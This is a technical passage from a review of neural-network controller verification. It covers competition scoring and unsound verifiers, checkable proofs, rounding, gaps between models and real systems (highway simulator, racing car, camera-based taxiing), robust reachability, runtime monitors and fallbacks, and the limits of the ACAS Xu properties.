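The best public record of verifier errors comes from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for tools that analyse networks in isolation. A tool earns 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for an incorrect answer (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). One error cancels 15 correct answers, which discourages guessing.

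However, the organisers usually do not know the right answers. When two tools disagree, the tool that returned "violated" has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it, so a false "violated" is easy to expose. If the counterexample is valid, the tools that returned "holds" lose points. If no tool finds a valid counterexample, "holds" counts as correct and earns 10 points, even if it is false.

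One of the 2026 benchmarks illustrates the problem. It tests whether two small vision transformers keep their answers when an image changes slightly, and its designers had removed most cases in which they could find a counterexample. A tool called ACT returned "holds" on all 200 instances and took first place on the benchmark. The competition's overall winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks for the other 77 as well. These answers may all be correct, but the competition has no way to check them. Ladner and colleagues report the designers' warning that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound tools.

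SoundnessBench addresses this weakness. Its designers, the team behind alpha-beta-CROWN, built networks with counterexamples that standard search methods have difficulty finding. In the 2025 edition all 50 properties were false, so any "holds" was probably the result of a bug. Three tools have results:

| Tool | Counterexamples found | "Holds" answers | Points, strict check | Points, check with tolerance |
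|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 420 | −1,500 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 180 | −2,700 |

The last two columns differ because of floating point. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample can produce different outputs on different hardware, so it may violate the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of scores, one with a strict check that required the replayed output to violate the property exactly, and one that allowed a tolerance of one millionth. Under the strict check, alpha-beta-CROWN gets credit for 50 counterexamples and all 30 "holds" answers count as correct, even though at least 18 properties then score as both true and false.

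Ordinary benchmarks were also affected. On a set of 200 image-classification problems, NNV returned "holds" 190 times and alpha-beta-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19 problems. NNV came first under the strict check with 1,900 points, but with the tolerance it was penalized for 19 false "holds" answers and finished last with −1,140. Across the regular track, the tolerance raised the number of incorrect answers from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV, and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, which bases "holds" on sampling and whose developer describes such answers as unsound.

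The organisers changed the rule for 2026. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier tolerances could alter the problem, so two contradictory answers might both count as correct. A counterexample must now meet the input conditions exactly, and the organisers run it in one fixed software environment. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns full points, but the other tools lose none. This is fairer in borderline cases, but a false "holds" near the boundary may again go unpenalised.

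The 2026 edition of SoundnessBench has 60 properties, and its designers no longer state that all are false. Five tools each have 14 accepted "holds" answers, so 14 of the properties are probably true. Alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and received one penalty, while NeuralSAT found 13 and received eight penalties. These penalties are harder to interpret than the 2025 results because the organisers count missing or invalid counterexamples together with wrong verdicts.

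The same applies to the totals for the 2026 regular track. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 instances with one penalty. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties, nnenum 58 and the newcomer Agate 955. Agate's developer reports that a late bug produced invalid counterexamples, which anyone can catch by running the network. The leading tools' record is reassuring, but their penalties are only a lower limit on their errors, because false "holds" answers that nobody refuted are not counted.

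### Proofs that another program can check

When a verifier returns "violated", it can also output an input that others can test. Researchers have been working on an equivalent for "holds", in which the verifier outputs a proof and a much smaller program checks it. Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, an established verifier, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022).

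The toy network from the beginning, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, shows the idea. To prove that y never exceeds 1.5, assume that it does reach at least 1.5 and derive a contradiction. The proof splits at x = 0. If x is zero or more, the network reduces to y = x, and three facts apply:

x ≤ 1

−y ≤ −1.5

y − x = 0

The left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to −0.5, so 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. If x is zero or less, then y = −x, and the facts −x ≤ 1, −y ≤ −1.5 and y + x = 0 add up to the same contradiction.

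The written proof consists of the split and, for each case, the number to multiply each fact by before adding them. Here every multiplier is 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities like these has no solution. Finding the splits and multipliers can take hours on a large network, but the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, then multiply and add. It needs none of the verifier's search code and can calculate with exact fractions, so neither a bug nor a rounding error in the verifier can make a correct checker accept a false proof.

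Ladner and colleagues also cite later work, including a method by Elboher and colleagues (2025) for verifiers that first simplify the network, and *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer. The competition does not yet require such proofs, but its 2025 and 2026 reports name them as a long-term goal.

The case for independently checked proofs is getting stronger as people change how they write verifiers. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 instances in the regular track without a penalty. That record is good evidence that the tool is reliable on the kinds of problems in the competition. For a new problem that no other tool can solve, a proof checked by a separate program would be better evidence.

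When such a check uses exact fractions, it proves a statement about the real-number network and does not cover rounding in the deployed program. It also depends on a correct translation of the network and the property into inequalities, because a checker can accept a valid proof of a misread property. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's original language for writing properties had no precise syntax or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. Version 2.0 of the language, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

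These proof methods deal only with networks, so for a learned controller they leave out the plant too. A checkable proof for the cruise controller would also have to justify each of the 50 steps in which the tool encloses the motion of the two cars.

### How much this matters for a controller that nobody has tampered with

In most such controllers, rounding is probably a minor problem. A cruise controller that commands zero acceleration passes the benchmark with about 15 metres to spare. By the benchmark's equations, to use up that margin, every command would have to be roughly 0.9 metres per second squared too high for the full 5 seconds. Single-precision rounding changes the result of each operation by at most six parts in 100 million. In a network of a hundred neurons with weights of ordinary size, the resulting error in a command should be thousands of times too small to matter.

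Reachability tools also tend to compute larger sets than necessary, and the excess often covers the rounding error by accident. A complete verifier gives less of this protection, because it may keep splitting until the property only just holds. This is consistent with Jia and Rinard's counterexamples, which they obtained from a complete verifier at near-zero margins.

Rounding deserves more attention when a small error can have a large effect. In VerticalCAS, if the two highest-scoring advisories are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the system issues and therefore the aircraft's acceleration for at least the next second. A proof covers this case if the tool follows every advisory that could have the highest score, using bounds wide enough to include the rounding error. Rounding is also a concern with long horizons and tight specifications, as in the CartPole benchmark.

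An honest team is most likely to lose its guarantee by compressing the network after verifying it. Half precision (16 bits), which many chips use to save time and energy, changes each result by up to about 0.05%, roughly 8,000 times as much as single precision. Eight-bit formats are coarser still. The compressed controller is a different network, so the team should verify that network. Alternatively, it can add an error interval to every command in the closed-loop analysis and show separately that the compressed network's commands stay within that interval.

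Bugs in verifiers are a more serious concern because they can produce "holds" without an attacker, even for a property that fails by a wide margin. Closed-loop results also receive less cross-checking than those in VNN-COMP, since only four tools took part in the 2026 ARCH-COMP round and some problems had only one successful proof. One of the four, CORA, returned 18 false "holds" answers on SoundnessBench in 2025. Those errors do not show that its ARCH-COMP verdicts are wrong, because it uses different set representations for closed loops, but they are a reason to check those verdicts independently.

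A team can search for counterexamples by running the deployed program, which tests the rounding and the verifier's verdict together. It can also run a second verifier, provided the two are independent. SuperSimple, a small tool in the 2026 competition, uses the same bound-propagation library as alpha-beta-CROWN, so an error in that library could make both return the same false "holds".

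## What happens when the real system differs from the model?

Even if the verifier is correct and the program is faithful, the equations for the plant, its sensors and its surroundings may not match the real system. One research group examined such a mismatch in a highway simulator, and another measured its effects on a small physical car.

### The highway simulator

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves a theorem about a model of single-lane highway driving with two cars, the ego car and one other. In the model, the cars never collide, however long the trip, if the ego car makes a decision at least every T seconds and only chooses accelerations that pass a safety test. The paper states the theorem in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with continuous motion, and proves it with the theorem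 prover KeYmaera X.

When the ego car is behind, the test checks whether it could still stop in time if the car ahead braked as hard as possible. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second and the car ahead can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, which would stop it in 90 metres. If the ego car's brakes are guaranteed to deliver only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 112.5 metres, so the gap must exceed 22.5 metres even if it brakes immediately. If it coasts until its next decision, T = 1 second later, it travels another 30 metres, so the gap must exceed 52.5 metres.

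The theorem covers every controller whose actions always pass this test. The guarantee therefore applies to a network if a verifier can show that the network never chooses a failing action in a relevant state. None of the networks in the study met this condition, so the crashes described below did not involve a proved controller.

The theorem did not apply to the networks supplied with the case study. In the written specification, a network can brake, coast or accelerate, but in the simulator, highway-env, the supplied networks raised or lowered a target speed in steps of 5 metres per second. If the car was travelling at 10 metres per second and the target was 20, "brake" lowered the target to 15, so the car sped up.

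Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network that controlled acceleration directly. The simulator still differed from the specification in other ways. It always gave the ego car full braking power, although the specification allows less, and the cars ahead rarely braked hard. Training therefore did little to teach the new network how to handle an emergency. A verifier found 14,917 input regions where the network's action failed the safety test. Simulations that started from a point in each region produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

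The researchers trained a second network in traffic where the other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round. It completed 1,000 random test runs with a braking car ahead and never crashed. But the verifier found 11,059 failing regions, which led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops.

In 221 of the simulations for this second network, the ego car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which the theorem rules out. These crashes occurred because the simulator uses Euler's method, which advances in short time steps and treats speed as constant within each step. For a braking car, this overestimates the distance travelled. A car that brakes from 30 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop, but Euler's method gives 91.5 metres with ten steps per second and 90.15 with a hundred. When Prebet and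 colleagues used finer steps, these false crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes that the network caused remained.

Throughout the study, Prebet and colleagues treat the written specification as correct and the simulator as wrong, though they acknowledge that in other projects the model may be wrong instead. Deciding which is closer to the truth would require data from real roads, which the study does not include.

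### The racing car

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) compared a proof with a physical machine. They used an F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car, which drove through hallways with right-angled corners at up to about 2.4 metres per second. The car's lidar measured distances by sending out laser rays in many directions, and a network with two hidden layers turned 21 of these distances into a steering angle.

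The property to prove was that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take the first corner, if it started anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway. The proof needed the equations of motion and an equation for each lidar ray. In a hallway, a ray's reading equals the distance to the wall divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the perpendicular to the wall.

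The researchers trained twelve such networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Their tool, Verisig, verified seven, ran out of time on four and crashed on one. They then drove the car ten times with each network in real hallways with the same dimensions as the model. The hallways had reflective surfaces, and when a ray bounces off one, the lidar registers open space where there is a wall. So the researchers ran the whole experiment twice, once with most of these surfaces covered and once with them exposed.

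| Networks | Verification | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trained with DDPG | verified | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 trained with DDPG | out of time | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 5 trained with TD3 | verified | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 1 trained with TD3 | tool crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

When Ivanov and colleagues covered the surfaces, the verified networks completed 64 of 70 runs safely (91%) and the others 45 of 50 (90%), so having a proof made almost no difference. These results don't support their conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when conditions resemble the model. They are better evidence that the model was fairly accurate when few rays went missing.

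With the surfaces exposed, the two verified DDPG networks crashed in 18 of 20 runs. They did worse than the four DDPG networks without a proof.

The model wrongly assumed that every lidar ray returns the distance to the first wall in its path. Covering the surfaces removed most of the crashes, which is good evidence that this assumption was false. Ivanov and colleagues also saw a similar pattern when they deleted five rays near the corner in simulation. A DDPG network that had failed all ten runs with the surfaces exposed was safe in 24% of these simulations, while two TD3 networks that had passed nine of ten were safe in 75% and 83%. Lidar faults also caused the crashes that remained after the surfaces were covered.

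The verification results hinted at the problem. Verisig splits the starting range into small pieces and makes them smaller when a proof fails. The TD3 proofs worked with pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, but both DDPG proofs needed pieces of 0.2 centimetres, which suggests that the DDPG networks were more sensitive to small changes in their inputs. Two networks are too few to show that piece size predicts real crashes, but a report that gives only the verdict "verified" omits this difference.

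### Why cameras are the hardest case

The lidar equation failed on shiny surfaces, but it gave the right reading for an ordinary wall. No such equation exists for a camera. An image of a runway depends on the light, the weather, skid marks and worn paint as well as the aircraft's position. To state which inputs a proof should cover, an engineer would have to define every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway.

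*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a trained image generator in place of the camera. The test case is a Cessna with a camera on its wing, taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. From each image, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ. A simple rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

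The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from the training images. It takes p, θ and two further numbers, called latents, which account for differences between images taken from the same state, such as whether a centreline dash is visible. Katz and colleagues joined the generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixel values, so ordinary verification tools can handle it. The researchers proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large set of states. They also proved that if it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

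All of this holds for images that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on 10,000 flight-simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists two simplifications that made the analysis feasible. The images shrank from 200 × 360 colour pixels to 8 × 16 grey ones, and a smaller network trained to imitate the original generator replaced it. The smaller images affect the controller as well as the model, since a deployed system would have to shrink its camera images in the same way.

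The range of the latents is also a choice. Katz and colleagues first let each latent vary from −1 to 1. After seeing initial verification results, they found that the generator often produced unrealistic images near the edges of this range, so they narrowed it to −0.8 to 0.8, which leaves 64% of the original area. This was reasonable, and their measure of image coverage hardly changed. But the latents have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which real conditions, if any, the narrower range excludes.

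That measure is the distance from each training image to the closest image that the generator can make. Katz and colleagues did not expect the generator to reproduce training images exactly, so the assumption that it can produce every image the camera will deliver is not literally true. The proof still holds if the steering command for each real image lies within the range that the verifier computed for generated images of the same state. Similarity between real and generated images makes this plausible but does not guarantee it, because a small change in pixels can sometimes cause a large change in a network's output. A more direct test would run the controller on recorded images and check whether each command falls within the computed range.

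Adding a disturbance to the model does not necessarily help with this problem. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, who verified the taxiing system with continuous control, replace the network with simple linear formulas plus an uncertainty wide enough to enclose the output of the controller joined to the image generator. This uncertainty covers the error in the linear formulas, but the proof does not cover any difference between the generator and the camera.

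In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) give the latents a physical meaning. Their image generator, a "world model", takes the state and a few physical quantities that describe conditions such as the lighting. They train it on simulated images for which they know these values. A proof for the older generator covers latents between −0.8 and 0.8, while a proof for the new one covers a stated range of physical conditions, which an operator can compare with those on a particular day. The new proof also allows the conditions to change independently at every step, so it does not assume steady light.

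The world model also produces more faithful images than the older GAN. On an emergency braking problem with colour images, it scores 0.823 for structural similarity to simulated frames it had not seen in training, where 1 means identical. The GAN scores 0.489 with about 130 times as many parameters.

However, the study's most complete verification result comes from a less faithful generator. Akinwande and colleagues divided the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They reached a verdict on every cell with an older greyscale GAN that scores only 0.449 for similarity, verifying 6,536 and finding violations in 3,464. With the colour world model, they verified 4,677, found violations in 3,498 and left 1,825 unresolved, nearly all of which they had not yet analysed. For the colour version, they also replaced the benchmark's perception network with one that is easier to verify.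 They note that they used only simulated images and that no formal guarantee connects either generator to a real camera. The proof still depends on an assumption about the camera, although the world model makes that assumption easier to state and test.

### How model error uses up a safety margin

A conclusion can still hold when the model is slightly wrong, provided the proof leaves a margin between the reachable states and the unsafe ones. The margin needed depends on how quickly the real and modelled systems diverge.

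Let the modelled closed loop follow y′ = f(y), and let the real one follow x′ = f(x) plus an error whose size never exceeds e. Both start in the same state. Suppose also that f has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its values at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between those states. If D is the distance between x and y, then

D′ ≤ L·D + e

The term e is fresh error from the model. The term L·D appears because the two systems, once apart, also move at different rates. Starting from D = 0, this inequality gives

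D(T) ≤ (e/L)(exp(LT) − 1)

With e = 0.1 and L = 1, the bound is about 0.17 after 1 second and 14.7 after 5 seconds. If a proof shows that the modelled system always stays at least 1 unit from the unsafe states, this bound guarantees the real system's safety for only about 2.4 seconds.

A real system can drift from its model as fast as the bound allows. If the model is x′ = x and the real system is x′ = x + 0.1, both starting at zero, the distance between them equals the bound at every moment. If the model is instead x′ = −x, the same error never moves the real system more than 0.1 from the model, because the dynamics pull every deviation back towards zero. The formula gives the same bound in both cases because the Lipschitz constant is the same. A well-designed controller usually makes the closed loop behave more like the second case.

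The cruise control benchmark shows how loose the general formula can be. Suppose the ego car's controller commands zero acceleration, but the car accelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared more than modelled. After 5 seconds, it is 6.25 metres further forward and 2.5 metres per second faster than the model predicts. Since the distance rule includes 1.4 seconds of travel at the current speed, the error uses up 9.75 metres of a margin of about 15 metres. For the same car, ignoring air drag, L is about 2.24 and the general formula gives a bound of 16 kilometres on the deviation. The formula is useful as a warning that a small error can grow quickly, but for a practical estimate, the reachability analysis itself has to include the model error.

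### Robust reachability

A robust reachability proof must hold for every disturbance up to a stated size that could act on the modelled system at any moment. It assumes that the model's errors stay within that bound, instead of assuming that the model is exact.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this to errors in perception as well as in motion. It models the camera and its perception network together by assuming that the estimated state equals the true state plus an error within given limits. The method assigns each state a value, which is the smallest safety margin that any allowed sequence of disturbances and estimation errors could produce from that state. It computes these values backwards from the end of the horizon. If a state's value is positive, the system stays safe from there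 under all disturbances and errors within their limits.

For the taxiing aircraft, Lin and colleagues took the limits from the perception network's errors on simulated test images. With limits covering 99.68% of those errors, the team could guarantee that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds. The same controller fails the check when the limits cover 99.7%, although other steering rules pass.

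At 20 images per second, the remaining 0.32% amounts to about one image beyond the limits in each 20-second run, if errors in operation follow the same distribution. One such error might well be harmless, since the analysis already allows for the worst permitted error at every instant, but the theorem doesn't cover a run that contains one. Observed frequencies can support a separate, statistical claim about how often such errors will occur.

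The worst case is also hard to find by random testing. Lin and colleagues studied a rover that navigates around obstacles with an uncertain estimate of its position. They simulated 10,000 random error sequences from each starting state, but the simulations missed many of the unsafe states the analysis had found. Independent random errors tend to cancel out, whereas the worst errors keep pushing the rover in the same direction.

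Wider limits make the assumption safer but the proof harder, and if the limits are too wide, nothing can be proved. The method also takes a lot of computation. A grid with 101 points per dimension has about a million points in three dimensions and about a hundred million in four. The solver approximates the values between grid points, so strictly speaking the argument has a small gap.

The limits must reflect which combinations of errors occur, as well as how large the errors are. On the racing car, a few rays were wrong by metres while the others were nearly correct. A small error limit on every ray would exclude this fault. Limits that let any ray disappear at any time would include it, but they would also include many combinations that never occur in the hallway, and probably no proof would succeed.

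### Testing assumptions on recorded data

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Waite, Robey and colleagues used recordings from the racing car to find which rays actually go missing. They compared each recorded scan with the ideal scan, which the wall equation gives for the car's estimated position, and marked a ray as missing if the two differed by more than a threshold. Then they trained a network to predict the missing rays from the car's position and the ideal scan. Their new lidar model sets the rays that the network predicts will be missing to the maximum range and leaves the others unchanged.

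To check the new model, they used it to simulate four of the original controllers and compared the results with the physical runs. The figures below are for the version they later used in a proof.

| Controller | Safe physical runs | Safe simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer | 80% | 88% |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer | 90% | 92% |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer | 90% | 98% |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer | 0% | 29% |

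Waite and colleagues describe the crash counts as very close, which is fair for the first three controllers, given that each made only ten physical runs. The fourth never completed a physical run safely but completes 29% of its simulated runs safely, so the new model overestimates the safety of the worst controller. The researchers had only 115 recorded trajectories and trained the model on all of them, leaving none for testing. The steering commands for modelled and real scans agree well on average but occasionally differ by the full steering range of 30 degrees.

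Comparing crashes and steering commands is still more informative than comparing raw measurements. If the model loses a ray next to the one that was lost in reality, the scans differ but the car may steer the same way. A single wrong ray can also change the steering considerably.

Waite and colleagues then added a network that restores the missing distances, and proved that the car takes the corner safely with the learned lidar model. This proof allows for missing rays, but only where the model predicts them, and moving a metal cabinet into the hallway could change where they occur. They left testing on a physical car to future work, so it is unknown how well the new guarantee transfers.

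One recorded measurement outside the assumed range is enough to refute an assumption, but measurements inside the range support it only for conditions like those in the recording. The test would have been easy for the racing car, because the missing rays are plainly visible when a recorded scan is compared with the equation's prediction.

### Runtime monitors

Recordings cannot include future conditions, but software called a runtime monitor can check during operation whether an assumption or a safety condition still holds. Some assumptions are easy to monitor, such as a limit on the time since the controller's last command. Others involve quantities that no sensor measures directly, so a monitor can only estimate how likely those assumptions are to hold.

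*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to combine confidence estimates for the assumptions behind a proof. The method starts with a proof that the system is safe if a list of assumptions holds. The experiments use two assumptions, one about the system's state and one about whether the observations fit the modelled motion and sensor noise. A separate monitor for each assumption outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers calibrate the monitors on separate data, so that an assumption with a confidence of 0.8 holds in about 80% of such cases. They then combine the outputs into one confidence that the proof still applies.

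If safety requires both assumptions, the simplest way to combine the confidences is to multiply them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. A weighted average is another option, but it can hide a failed assumption. With equal weights, confidences of 0.95 and 0.1 average to 0.525, while their product is 0.095.

Ruchkin and colleagues prove a limit on the product's average calibration error. Write M₁ and M₂ for the two confidences and e₁ and e₂ for the largest calibration errors of the two monitors. The limit is the larger of 4e₁e₂ and

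√(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂

where Var is the variance. If both monitors have a maximum error of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is about 0.14. For the weighted average, the corresponding limit never falls below 0.5, which is nearly useless on a scale from 0 to 1.

These results require the two assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known. This matters most for backup systems, where safety needs only one of two sensors to work. If each works with probability 0.9 and they fail independently, at least one works with probability 0.99. If they always fail together, for example because fog blinds both, that probability is only 0.9, and the chance of losing both is 0.1 instead of 0.01, ten times as high.

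Ruchkin and colleagues tested several ways of combining the outputs of two monitors on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. For the car, the monitors had average calibration errors of 0.285 and 0.241 when used individually to predict whether a run would be safe. The product of their outputs reduced the error to 0.129. For the underwater vehicle, the product had an error of 0.107, hardly better than the 0.111 of the better single monitor. No method was best throughout. One that learns from joint data on both monitors was best at telling safe runs from unsafe ones underwater, but it had the worst calibration on the car.

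Overconfidence is the more dangerous kind of error, since a false alarm usually only wastes time. The proof guarantees that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so the probability of safety is at least as high as the probability that they hold. If a monitor does not overestimate the probability that the assumptions hold, its estimate is therefore not too high for the probability of safety either. Engineers can square the product to get a more cautious estimate. On the underwater vehicle, this removed the measured overconfidence but more than doubled the average calibration error, to 0.239. On the car, it barely changed overconfidence.

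Low confidence is harder to interpret, because a system can stay safe after its proof has stopped applying. An alarm therefore predicts danger well only if breaking the assumptions usually leads to failure. Ruchkin and colleagues give the example of a proof that assumes no sensor noise, whose monitor would raise an alarm almost constantly on any real system.

### What a fallback needs

An alarm prevents an accident only if something safer can take over. Prebet and colleagues tried two arrangements on their first highway network. In one, a monitor checks each action against the theorem's safety test and replaces a failing action with braking. In the other, called a shield, the software chooses the network's highest-rated action that passes the test. When the car ahead braked hard, the network alone crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs, all of which started from states where braking could still prevent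 a crash. It never crashed with either arrangement.

This is strong experimental support, although the theorem does not strictly imply the result, because the simulator breaks some of the theorem's assumptions. Those differences also caused a problem for the shield, which normally checks the network's actions only while the surroundings behave as modelled. In highway-env, this would have switched the shield off in most states and left the network unsupervised, so Prebet and colleagues relaxed the check. They also had to adjust its speed limits, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds that the model rules out. In any design of this kind, engineers have to decide what the shield does when the real system stops matching the model.

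A fallback also needs its own safety argument, which must cover every state in which the monitor might switch to it. In the highway example, the theorem provides this argument by proving that braking keeps the ego car clear of the car ahead. If the other car is behind, the fallback is to accelerate. A car with traffic close ahead and behind cannot do both, and the theorem does not cover that situation because its model includes only one other car.

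The fallback should not depend on the component that has just failed. If the racing car's lidar fails to detect a wall, a braking routine that uses the same lidar will not detect it either. Some systems also have no obvious safe fallback. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot stop the way a car can stop in its lane. Prebet and colleagues regard the lack of a safe fallback as one reason to verify the network in advance.

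### When the alarm comes too late

Suppose both cars on the highway travel at 30 metres per second with 20 metres between them, and both can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If the ego car brakes at the same moment as the car ahead, they never touch. If it brakes one second later, it hits the car ahead 3.5 seconds after it starts braking, at a relative speed of 5 metres per second. Once that first second has passed, no controller can prevent the collision. A late alarm can't restore the guarantee, but it is still worth having because it reduces the harm. Without any braking, the ego car would hit the car ahead at a relative speed of about 14 metres per second.

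Akinwande and colleagues' emergency braking results include many starting states from which any controller would fail. In the benchmark's equations, full braking slows the car at 7.93 metres per second squared, which is too little to stop before the obstacle from about 32% of the distances and speeds they analysed. They found violations in about 35% of the cells, so most of the violations come from these states.

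The proof therefore has to include the whole delay between a fault and the fallback's effect, including the time to take a measurement, for the monitor's confidence to drop, and for the brakes to respond. A monitor that waits for several observations before raising an alarm makes fewer mistakes but adds to the delay. At 30 metres per second, an extra half second requires another 15 metres.

When a fault develops predictably, engineers can calculate the deadline for responding in advance. Lin and colleagues do this for a rover designed for long drives through the lunar night. The rover estimates its position from camera images, and in the dark the possible error in each coordinate grows by 0.1 metres every second. Headlights reset the error to zero but use a lot of energy. The researchers first compute the states from which the rover could crash even with its lights always on. They then compute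 how long it can drive in the dark before the growing error could lead it into one of those states. The rover switches its lights on by that deadline, without waiting for an alarm. A neural network trained to imitate the rover's original controller has to switch them on slightly earlier, because it is less robust to position errors. Both calculations rely on the error growing no faster than 0.1 metres per second.

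## What if the property proved is not the property wanted?

Even with a correct verifier, a faithful program and an accurate model, a proof may establish a property other than the one its users care about. A well-documented case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural networks have been a standard test for verifiers since 2017.

### What the ten ACAS Xu properties require

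Every second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories to the aircraft it protects (the ownship): "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn left or right. Its designers calculated scores for millions of encounter states in advance and stored them in tables of about 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables. The system picks a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which is zero if they fly at the same altitude. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the ownship's, and both speeds. The network scores the five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

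Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a verifier of that name and used it to check ten properties of these networks.

| Property | Situation | Required output | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, much slower intruder | score of "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | holds on 41, no verdict on 4 |
| 2 | same as property 1 | "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | violated on 35, holds on 1 |
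| 3 | intruder straight ahead, oncoming | "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 | holds |
| 4 | intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 | holds |
| 5 | close intruder approaching from the left | strong right | 1 | holds |
| 6 | distant intruder | clear of conflict | 1 | holds |
| 7 | large vertical separation | no strong turn | 1 | no verdict |
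| 8 | large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated |
| 9 | nearby intruder, previous advisory weak right | strong left | 1 | holds |
| 10 | distant intruder, previous advisory strong left | clear of conflict | 1 | holds |

Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the ownship. It covers only cases where the ownship is flying at 980 feet per second or faster and the intruder at 960 or faster. In every such case, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, so the system has to advise a turn.

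All ten properties restrict a network's inputs and constrain its scores for a single evaluation. None includes equations of motion, so none specifies that the aircraft stay apart. In the situations property 3 covers, aircraft at the same altitude cannot stay apart, because they approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the ownship about 22 feet sideways, but any horizontal distance below 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Property 5 applies to aircraft at the same altitude that are 250 to 400 feet apart, which is already a near mid-air collision.

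Katz and colleagues did not present these properties as a proof of collision avoidance, which they left to future work. Julian and Kochenderfer, who had both worked on Reluplex, call the properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019).

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks in closed loop with two moving aircraft. Their assumptions favour the system. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the sensors make no errors. The intruder flies in a straight line, while the ownship follows each advisory at once and turns at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. An encounter is unsafe if, at any of the one-second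 checks, the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other with no vertical separation.

The method starts from the near-collisions and works backwards. Bak and Tran divide the unsafe states into about 1.27 million pieces. For each piece, they use the equations of motion to calculate which states lead into it one second later under a given advisory. They round these earlier states to a grid and run the networks on the grid points to find where the system would have issued that advisory. They discard the other states and go back another second. If no earlier states remain, no encounter can end in that piece. If the search gets beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a route from a permitted start to a near-collision. Rounding changes the controller slightly, so Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks and refine the grid if the replay is safe.

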